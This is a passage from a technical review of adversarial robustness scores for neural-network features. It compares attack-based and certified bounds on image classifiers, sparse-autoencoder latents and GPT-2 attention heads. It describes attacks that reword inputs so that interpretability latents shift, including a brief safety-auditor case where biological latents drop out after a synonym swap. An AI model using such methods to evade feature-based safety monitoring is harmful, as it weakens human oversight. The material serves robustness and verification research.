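| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 75% |

Unit B is the easiest to move but would need the largest change to flip the answer, and A is the reverse. Only the last column combines how easily a unit moves with how far it must move, and rescaling a unit doesn't change that column. No unit can flip the answer alone. Together, the three could close 125% of the gap, but only if a single input change moves them all as far as they can go in the harmful direction.

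Suri and Evans tested their measure with attacks aimed at one unit at a time. Each attack searches for an image that makes the network respond as if only that unit had changed by the required amount. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an L∞ budget of 8/255, attacks on the most sensitive unit succeeded 34.1% of the time. Trying the 16 most sensitive units in turn succeeded 99.9% of the time, as often as PGD on the whole classifier.

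These attacks don't show that one unit causes the failure, because the other units can change too. Some attacks succeeded even when they targeted units that barely vary, and probably no input can change those units by the required amount. The targeted unit seems to have mainly steered the search.

Suri and Evans also trained a network with a penalty on how much the classifier relies on single units. PGD fooled this network 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a network trained on L∞ adversarial examples, and Suri and Evans describe their network as the more robust of the two against such attacks. However, their own 16-unit attack fooled it 66.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the adversarially trained network. Judged by the most successful attack on each, their network is clearly less robust than the adversarially trained one, although it is much more robust than an ordinary network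 and nearly as accurate on clean images.

What activates a latent in a sparse autoencoder can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents from two Gemma 2 models an input score, for how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens it should promote, and an output score, for how much amplifying the latent promotes those tokens. Few latents scored high on both. One latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while a latent for "hair" had 0 and 0.81. Neither score involves an adversary, but the result is a reason not to infer a latent's effect from what activates it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) similarly argues that scores that rank latents by observation don't quantify how much the output should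 change when someone edits the latent.

### Swapping and suppressing units

A more direct test is to change some units and see how the network's output changes. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, ran a network on a clean image and on its adversarial version. They then replaced a few first-layer channels in the clean run with the same channels from the adversarial run and ran the later layers on the result.

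In a CIFAR-10 network with 16 such channels, replacing one channel lowered accuracy by at most 19%. Replacing three at once lowered it by up to 98%, although most of the 560 possible triples had little effect. The channels that did the most damage alone also did the most damage in groups, but the single-channel results gave little idea of how badly the network would fail when several channels were replaced together.

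The amount of damage also depended on the attack. With two other attacks, accuracy collapsed only after Coppola and Lee replaced almost all the channels, even though ranking the triples by their effect on the class scores gave nearly the same order. More harmful channels tended to have larger weights, but that correlation is hard to interpret because rescaling a channel changes the size of its weights without changing the effect of replacing it.

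Zhang and colleagues' evidence is mostly correlational. For each CIFAR-10 class, they attacked images from other classes until the network assigned the images to that class. The rank correlation between the units' sensitivity and their contribution to the attacked class averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. They repeated the test on 200 ImageNet classes and found correlations above 0.40 for more than half.

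This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because rescaling a unit changes its sensitivity but not its contribution. If the attack changes every unit's activation at least a little, we could rescale the units to make the correlation exactly 1 or −1 without changing the network's outputs. Both rankings also depend on the unit's activation on the attacked image. A unit that is inactive on clean images and strongly active on attacked ones will therefore rank high in sensitivity, and also in contribution if its readout weight is positive.

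Zhang and colleagues also scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen, less sensitive units, averaging the results over three such choices. When they multiplied the outputs by 0.95, the two modified networks were about equally accurate on clean images, and the one with its sensitive units suppressed was slightly more robust. At about 0.7, that network's clean accuracy collapsed, while the comparison network still worked.

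The collapse shows that the network relies on these units, but activation size may explain much of it. Raw sensitivity tends to be higher for units with large activations. Multiplying a contribution of 10 by 0.7 reduces it by 3, while multiplying a contribution of 0.5 by 0.7 reduces it by only 0.15. A fairer comparison would use less sensitive units with equally large contributions.

Their best evidence comes from training. They added a penalty to adversarial training that held selected units steady, and measured accuracy under PGD:

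| Units held steady | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| A random tenth | 35.5% |
| All | 37.9% |
| The most sensitive tenth | 39.6% |

The choice of units mattered, so the ranking seems somewhat useful. But the gain over ordinary adversarial training is only 2.2 points, and it could disappear under a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

### Class selectivity

A property of single units can even predict opposite things about two kinds of robustness. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied how strongly units prefer one class. Their selectivity index is

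(μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μrest its average on the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. Rescaling cancels in the ratio, so this measure avoids the scale problem, though it still depends on the axes.

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a loss term that rewarded or penalized selectivity, which gives better evidence of its effect on robustness than a correlation among finished networks. Penalizing selectivity raised a ResNet18's accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions from 13.5% to 17%, but less selective networks were less robust to gradient attacks. Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Units became more selective when networks were trained on PGD examples, and less selective when they were trained with a method for resisting corruptions.

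Their explanation fits the argument about joint worst cases. They measured each unit's gradient with respect to the input and found that it varied more in selective networks, both between images and between units. In less selective networks, the units were more sensitive to the input on average, and more uniformly sensitive, which may let one perturbation change many of them at once.

Gradient masking is a concern because selective units are often silent. Leavitt and Morcos checked for it and report that it does not fully explain the result. Their PGD attack also used steps of only 0.0001 with a budget of 16/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack needs 628 steps to use the full budget. Still, the reversal means that a score based on random noise or ordinary corruptions could predict the opposite of how the network performs against an adversary.

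### Tests across networks

The most direct test would be to score the features of many networks and check whether the scores predict accuracy under attack. Recent work comes close but has not run this test. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, added small random noise to images and measured how much a network's activations changed. They compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones on each of two datasets, and the ordinary network's activations changed much more.

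On CIFAR-10, the three networks' accuracies under PGD attack were 0%, 47.19% and 47.32%. The last two are nearly equal, so this is effectively a comparison of two groups, and any quantity that adversarial training lowers would separate them. The measure also combines all the chosen units into one number, uses random noise instead of an adversary, and changes when someone rescales a unit.

Scores for whole layers or whole networks have predicted failures better. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for defended classifiers, estimated how steeply each layer's output can change near an image. Among networks with the same architecture, it found a clear relationship between this steepness and accuracy under attack. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that a score based on the spatial frequencies an ImageNet classifier uses correlates with its errors under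 gradient attacks. Because neither result concerns single units, they don't show whether a score for one unit is meaningful.

A strong correlation between feature scores and network robustness may hold only for one attack budget. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many models' scores on a range of benchmarks with their accuracy under attack, and some of the correlations changed markedly as the attack grew stronger. A convincing test of per-feature scores would therefore need several budgets. It would also need networks that span many levels of robustness even when trained the same way.

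## How can a feature's worst case be bounded by proof?

An attack can show that a feature shifts by at least some amount, but proving an upper limit on the shift requires an argument that covers every permitted input change. Programs called verifiers produce such arguments automatically, and the resulting limit is called a certified bound. Unlike a weak attack, a loose certified bound overstates how far the feature can shift, so the feature looks more fragile than it is.

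Most verifiers are designed for whole classifiers and try to prove that no change within the budget alters the answer. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the share of images a verifier proves robust is a lower limit on the true share, while the share that survives an attack is an upper limit. In one of the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the upper limit was 48%. A slow verifier proved 22% of the images robust. Running a faster one first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, raised this to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The true share is therefore between 36% and 48%. Bounds on a feature combine in the same way. If one method proves a shift of at most 2 and another proves a shift of at most 1.4, we can keep the second bound.

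Computing the exact worst case is possible in principle but often takes too long. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the smallest change that flips a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete. Every known exact method can therefore take exponentially longer as the network grows. Reluplex, an early exact program, could need several hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden units. So practical verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and tighten them as far as time allows.

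### Intervals

The simplest method, interval propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the method uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice and gives a range for every unit.

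Consider two features at the input (1, 0), where the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.5:

- D = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)
- S = ReLU(3x1)

Here x1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then lie between 0 and 2, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The interval rule for a difference puts D between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. But D can't reach 2, because the first ReLU equals 2 only when x1 is 1.5, and the second equals 0 only when x1 is 0.5. Since the ReLUs change neither value, D is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which stays between −1 and 1.

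For S, the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 around a clean value of 3, which is exactly right.

| Feature | True shift | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Interval propagation ranks D as more fragile than S, although S shifts further. The ranking is wrong because the method treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently, when they share the same inputs.

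The error can grow with every layer. Suppose each unit has 100 incoming weights, all equal to 0.1 or −0.1. The interval rule makes a unit's range up to ten times as wide as its inputs' ranges, while 100 unrelated input changes of size 1 would typically change the unit by about 1. After five such layers, the range could be 100,000 times as wide as at the start.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by tracking formulas instead of ranges. It starts at the feature and substitutes one layer at a time until the formula contains only the network's inputs. In the example, the two ReLUs are always on, so the method obtains D = 2·x2, which gives the exact bound. Boetius and colleagues note that the method adds no error when every step is linear.

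The difficulty is a ReLU that the adversary can switch on or off, which verifiers call unstable. Suppose its pre-activation z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues, traps the ReLU between two straight lines. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, use a common version in which both lines have the same slope, s = u/(u − l):

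s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l) for every z between l and u.

If the adversary in the example can move each coordinate by 1, both sums range from −1 to 3, and both ReLUs become unstable. The slope is 3/4, so each ReLU lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. To bound D from above, take the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second:

D ≤ 0.75(x1 + x2) + 0.75 − 0.75(x1 − x2) = 1.5·x2 + 0.75 ≤ 2.25.

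By symmetry, D is at least −2.25. The true range is −2 to 2, and interval bounds would give −3 to 3. In general, once the formula contains only inputs, the last step is the same as in the linear case, and the worst change is the budget times the dual norm of the coefficients.

The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and CROWN chooses the slope separately for each unit to reduce the error. A newer tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

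### Reading off a bound for every unit

To draw the two lines for a ReLU, the verifier needs l and u. It bounds the units of the first layer, uses those bounds to compute bounds for the second, and continues to the output. This gives a proved lower and upper value for every hidden unit. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can extract these values from verifiers of the CROWN family.

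Proved bounds on a unit's pre-activation convert directly into robustness scores. If the pre-activation lies between −1 and 3, the activation lies between 0 and 3, so a clean activation of 1 can shift by at most 2. If the upper bound u is negative, no permitted change can switch the unit on, and if the lower bound l is positive, none can switch it off. Robust usefulness on a set of images is at least the average of one number per image: the normalized feature's proved lower bound if the image is labelled +1, or minus its proved upper bound if the image is labelled −1.

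Interval propagation also works for inactive units, which can defeat a gradient attack. For ReLU(10x − 1) at x = 0 with a budget of 0.2, it bounds the pre-activation between −3 and 1, and therefore the activation between 0 and 1. The activation at x = 0 is 0, so the certified maximum shift is 1, which is correct. The certified shift still depends on the unit's scale.

The computation is manageable for moderately sized networks. Bounding layer k requires substituting backwards through k layers, so bounding every layer of a 20-layer network takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 layer steps. Zhang, Weng and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core to certify one input to a network with more than 10,000 units. At that rate, bounding every unit on 1,000 images would take about 17 hours.

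A feature that combines several units needs its own calculation, because combining the units' separate ranges can give a loose bound. In the example with a budget of 0.5, both ReLUs have an exact range of 0 to 2, but subtracting those ranges gives −2 to 2 for D. To avoid this, a user can add the combination to the network as an extra linear unit and substitute backwards from there. This works for any rotated feature and for the pre-activation of a sparse-autoencoder latent. A user interested in only one feature can also cut the network off at that feature and make it the output, so that all the verifier's computation goes into tightening that bound.

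### Branch and bound

If a linear bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, called branch and bound. Suppose we want to prove that D never exceeds 2.1 when each coordinate can move by 1:

1. Search for a counterexample. If one turns up, the claim is false.
2. Compute a linear bound. Here it is 2.25, which doesn't settle the question.
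3. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off. Within each case, that ReLU is linear.
4. Treat each case in the same way, and drop it once its bound is low enough.

With both ReLUs on, D equals 2·x2, which is at most 2. With only the first on, D equals x1 + x2. The second ReLU is off only if x1 is at most x2, so D is at most 2·x2, which is at most 2. With only the second on, D can't be positive. The pre-activations can't both be negative, because x1 would then have to be negative. So the exact maximum of D is 2.

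Two unstable ReLUs produce at most four cases, but 40 could produce about a trillion. Good linear bounds let the verifier drop most cases early, though it may still run out of time. If it does, the highest upper bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound on the feature.

De Palma and colleagues recommend reporting such unfinished cases separately. They look for the pixels that matter to a classifier's answer, in networks that include a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. Earlier methods treated a pixel as important whenever the verifier timed out, so much of the image seemed to matter. De Palma and colleagues instead sort pixels into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those it couldn't decide. Feature scores need the same distinction, because a high certified shift can mean either that the feature is fragile or that the proof is unfinished.

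The bound's looseness also varies by feature. It may be exact for a feature with few unstable ReLUs beneath it, but very loose for one that depends on thousands. Deep features, and features in which large contributions cancel, will tend to look more fragile than they are. Weak attacks instead make features that are usually off look robust. Using attacks and bounds together can show when the ranking of two features is uncertain. With a budget of 0.5, attacks and intervals place D's shift between 1 and 2 and S's at exactly 1.5, so either feature could be more fragile. The linear bound narrows D's shift to exactly 1, which shows that S is more fragile.

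### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant of a feature is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the feature by more than L·d. An adversary who can move the input by at most ε can therefore shift the feature by at most L·ε. For a network, the easiest Lipschitz constant to compute is the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. This product is a valid L because each norm is the largest factor by which its layer can stretch a change to its input, and a ReLU never stretches a change.

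The product is usually a loose bound because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100. Together, the two layers multiply each input by 1, so the true constant is at most 1. Five such pairs in a row would raise the product to 10 billion without changing the true constant.

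The product also includes units that are off everywhere near the image. Zhang, Weng and colleagues make the related criticism that bounds based on such norms don't account for the special properties of ReLU and can be very loose. In the example, the norms that match an adversary who can move every coordinate by 0.5 give bounds of 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 for D and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for S. These equal the interval bounds, so they rank D and S in the same wrong order.

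The product of norms is nearly useless for ranking units within a layer. All the units share the norms of the earlier layers, so their bounds differ only in the size of their own incoming weights. Ranking units by certified shift therefore just ranks them by weight size, which can be changed by rescaling the units. The product's advantage is that one quick calculation covers every possible input, whereas CROWN must be rerun for each image.

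### Smoothing

Another approach, called median smoothing, replaces the feature with one that is easier to certify. The new feature is the median of the original feature's values over many copies of the input, each with different random Gaussian noise added. Chiang and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Detection as Regression* to certify the positions of boxes that a network draws around objects, but it works for any function that returns a real number.

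Let g(x) be the median of f(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ in every input coordinate. For every change δ with an L2 length of at most ε,

q(Φ(−ε/σ)) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ q(Φ(ε/σ)).

Here q(p) is the value that f(x + noise) stays below with probability p, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. If ε is half of σ, the smoothed feature must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy values at the original input. This is because changing the input only moves the cloud of noisy inputs, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. An outcome with a probability of 31% under one cloud has a probability of at most 50% under the other.

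The median is a better choice than the mean for features without an upper limit, because a few enormous values can change the mean a lot but barely affect the median.

Smoothing only requires running the network on noisy inputs, so it works with any architecture, and the same runs give the percentiles of every unit. Because the percentiles are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%. Certifying thousands of units together requires a higher probability for each.

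The certificate applies to the smoothed feature g, not to the original feature f, so researchers can't use it to explain the original network. Suppose f equals 1 when x is between 0.10 and 0.11 and 0 everywhere else. An adversary who starts at x = 0 with a budget of 0.2 can shift f by 1. With σ = 0.25, noise lands in that interval less than 2% of the time, so the median, and therefore g, is 0 everywhere. This problem is particularly relevant to sparse-autoencoder latents, because a latent that is active on the clean input has a smoothed value of 0 if noise switches it off more than half the time.

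The method also suits L2 budgets much better than L∞ budgets. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the certificate would need percentiles about seven standard deviations from the middle, far beyond what sampling can estimate. Raising σ to 1.74 would add enough noise to obscure the image.

### What current verifiers can handle

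The best public evidence on scale comes from the annual competition. In 2025, eight teams entered, and α,β-CROWN won, according to Kaulen and colleagues. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. In both years, α,β-CROWN combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are its 2026 results on five sets of problems:

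| Network | Number of weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 hidden units | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet, with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
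| Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the same size as the one that could take Reluplex hours, though the questions differ. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. The tool proved every claim about VGG-16, but the 18 problems included some in which the adversary could change only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller and the budget was only 1/255. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear steps than ordinary convolutional networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The ResNet and transformer problems also excluded images for which a basic linear method could prove the claim, so success rates on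 typical images would be higher.

Training matters a great deal. The competition included convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that adds a penalty based on interval bounds to training on adversarial examples. The network then learns weights that keep its intervals narrow. Ladner and colleagues give results for 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

| Data and L∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Proved correct under attack | Undecided |
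|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Unfinished proofs can obscure a comparison, as in the first two rows. The wide network's true accuracy under attack is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard-width network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The standard-width network has the higher proven minimum, but the wide network could be more robust.

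A network can also score better because it was trained to suit the method of proof. Maleki and colleagues warn that a network trained with one kind of bound can do badly when evaluated with another. If two networks were trained differently, a difference between their certified feature scores may partly reflect how well each suits the verifier.

Bounds on hidden units are most likely to be useful in small networks, in early layers, and in convolutional networks with up to a few million weights and certified training. In a deep classifier with ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a unit's certified range will probably be wider than the range of values it takes on real images, which makes the bound useless for ranking.

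Language models are harder still, although researchers have begun to certify sparse-autoencoder latents and attention heads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes output bounds for all of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The bounds include a safety factor chosen by experiment, so they are strong evidence rather than proofs. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of predictions at a budget of 0.002, but tests found that some certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 lowered the share to 40%, and the tests found no errors.

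Ordinary verifiers can also make mistakes. In 2026, the organizers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, and one from α,β-CROWN. The one from α,β-CROWN came from a set of problems with counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. The transformer problems could not expose such errors, because their designers had removed the images on which attacks succeeded. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but there were no known counterexamples to check those proofs against. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

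Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained for a budget of 8/255 classifies only 57.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary classifier that Suri and Evans attacked. A network with so much lower accuracy has probably learned different features, so tight bounds on its units are little help in understanding the units of the ordinary one.

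## What happens when attacks and proofs are compared on real features?

An attack bound and a certified bound on the same feature form a bracket, an interval that must contain the true score. Brackets show which parts of a ranking are established and which could result from a weak search or a loose proof.

### Ranking by bracket

For robust usefulness, the certified bound is the lower end of the bracket and the attack bound is the upper end. We can therefore conclude that feature A is more robust than feature B only if A's certified bound exceeds B's attack bound. For activation shift, where higher is worse, the largest shift the proof allows for A must be smaller than the shift an attack has achieved on B.

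Suppose three features have these bounds on their robust usefulness:

| Feature | Certified bound | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The features rank A, B, C in both columns, but the brackets establish only that A is more robust than C, because A's certified bound of 0.40 exceeds C's attack bound of 0.30. B could still be more robust than A, if the true values are 0.50 for B and 0.40 for A, or less robust than C, if they are 0.10 for B and 0.30 for C. An attack that lowered B's upper bound to 0.39 would show that A is more robust than B, as would a proof that raised A's certified bound above 0.50.

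### Latents in language models

Ladner and Althoff used both attacks and proofs on features from five language models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Some features were latents of sparse autoencoders. Others came from transcoders, which are built like sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of a transformer's feed-forward block from the block's input.

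In each test sentence, they picked the word with the most dictionary senses and reworded the text before it. The mildest rewording replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the text. They then compared the 20 most active latents at the chosen word before and after an attack. The overlap is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either, so 0.27 means that about eight or nine of the 20 stayed, and 0.05 means that about two did. These are the overlaps in each model's worst layer:

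| Model | Features | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
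| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

GPT-2's autoencoder looks much more fragile than its transcoder, while Gemma 2's autoencoder looks more robust than its transcoder. Neither order is established, because every number in the table is an attack bound. Ranking GPT-2's transcoder above its autoencoder would require a proof that the transcoder's overlap can't fall to 0.27.

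Ladner and Althoff computed certified overlaps for the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6. A latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range when each activation can vary within fixed limits. A latent provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining to make the autoencoder more robust, which gives a certified overlap of 0.05 to 0.08. The original autoencoder's attack bound for one synonym was at least 0.27 in every layer, so the two bounds don't determine whether two latents stay in the top 20 or eight do.

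Part of this gap comes from bounding each latent's range separately. If two latents have pre-activations 2 + u and 1 + u, with u between −1 and 1, their ranges overlap even though the first latent is always higher. Bounding their difference directly would rule out the second latent as a rival.

### Faithfulness and retraining

An autoencoder with the same latents active on every input would score a perfect overlap of 1, so a high overlap is not enough to make an autoencoder trustworthy. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the reconstruction gap, the largest error in any coordinate of the autoencoder's output. The attack gives the lower bound and the proof gives the upper bound.

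Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the verifier's computed range of errors reduced the certified gap by about 90%. It also made the autoencoder sparser, with 13.9 latents active on an average clean input instead of 74.4. This complicates the overlap score, because the top 20 will often include inactive latents.

The benefit depended on how far the activations could vary. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff let every activation vary by the same amount and retrained for each amount:

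| Permitted change in each activation | Median certified gap, original | Median certified gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At the smallest budget, the original autoencoder has the better certificate. The last row gives little information about either one. The search for a provable gap starts at 100 and doubles until a proof succeeds, and 51,200 is 100 doubled nine times.

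In Llama's autoencoder, which keeps the 32 highest-scoring of 131,072 latents, the brackets widened as the rewording became stronger. These are the results for layer 1:

| Rewording | Latents whose on/off state the proof left open | Median gap found by attack | Median certified gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4.1 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7.5 |
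| Full rephrasing | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10.3 |

After a full rephrasing, the proof settled the state of only 35 latents.

### What the proofs cover

To define the perturbation set, Ladner and Althoff ran the reworded sentences through the model and recorded the activations at the chosen word. They took the smallest box that contained all these vectors and had sides parallel to the coordinate axes. If two sentences gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 coordinates, so a large part of the box may not match any sentence.

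The proof covers the whole box, and the PGD attack can search anywhere inside it. Both bounds are therefore valid for the box, but only the certified bound also holds for the sentences used to build it. The 0.27 for GPT-2 is the overlap at bad points in these boxes, and the real synonym swaps may all have higher overlap. The safety auditor example has the same limitation. The synonym swap there changed "someone" to "somebody", but the biological latents dropped out at a point that PGD found inside the box. Li and colleagues' one-token attacks, by contrast, always produced an actual text.

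The box also depends on the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would put a different box around the same sentences, which could change how many latents provably survive.

Each certificate applies to one layer, because the boxes come from recorded activations. A proof for the whole model would have to start from the permitted inputs and show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff propose this as future work and estimate that their boxes at GPT-2's layer 6 are about five times too small.

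Even a tight bracket wouldn't show whether the fragility came from the autoencoder or the language model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, and Ladner and Althoff think this fragility may explain why retraining preserved so few of the top latents.

The overlap also describes a set of 20 latents and doesn't score any one of them, but the calculations behind it do contain results for single latents. In the original layer-6 autoencoder, an average of 8,433 of the 24,576 latents could be active somewhere in the box, so on average the other 16,143 provably stay off. Attack and proof have no gap between them on these on/off results, because the range of each pre-activation is exact. The remaining uncertainty is whether the box is the right perturbation set.

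### Attention heads in GPT-2

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that controls how much each token reads from itself and the tokens before it. The head computes a score for each of these tokens, and the one with the highest score gets the most attention. The difference between two of these scores is a feature in the usual sense, and rescaling it by a positive constant can't change which of the two tokens scores higher.

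*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether the top token stays the same when every coordinate of every input token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, can change by up to ε. Earlier work had classified heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. The new study used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice:

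| Head | Correct on clean inputs | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

The paper emphasizes the contrast between 100% and 1.7% and describes it as invisible when researchers inspect single inputs. But the two heads already differed on clean inputs. Heads 0.10 and 0.5 are a better example because they did almost equally well on clean inputs but very differently in the proofs.

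The paper gives no attack results for these sentences, so a low certified rate could reflect a loose proof. But the perturbation set includes the clean input, so the clean rate is an upper bound on the rate under attack. Under attack, head 0.1 can attend to the earlier name in at most 60% of the sentences, while head 0.10 provably does so in at least 95% at the two smaller budgets, so 0.10 is the more robust of the two. At a budget of 0.001, we can't rank 0.10 above 0.5, whose true rate could be as high as 98%.

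These budgets are too small to represent a change of wording. In BERT-tiny, a smaller language model, the two most similar tokens have embeddings that differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, so a budget of 0.002 doesn't allow any token to become another.

Attack results are available for broader tests of all the heads in a layer. At a budget of 0.001, the share of cases in which the top token stayed the same was:

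| Model and layer | Certified | Survived attack | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 35.4 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 69.6 |

Only the first row and the results for the four heads, all in layer 0, rest entirely on proof. For deeper layers, the method replaces the earlier part of the network with a linear approximation and adds a remainder term for the error. It estimates the largest possible error from 30 sampled points, then applies its safety factor. The paper also derives a remainder that is guaranteed to be large enough. In a four-layer toy model, the sampled estimates were at most 1.33% of that guaranteed value. A certificate based on the sampled remainder isn't a proof, even though a much larger, guaranteed remainder exists.

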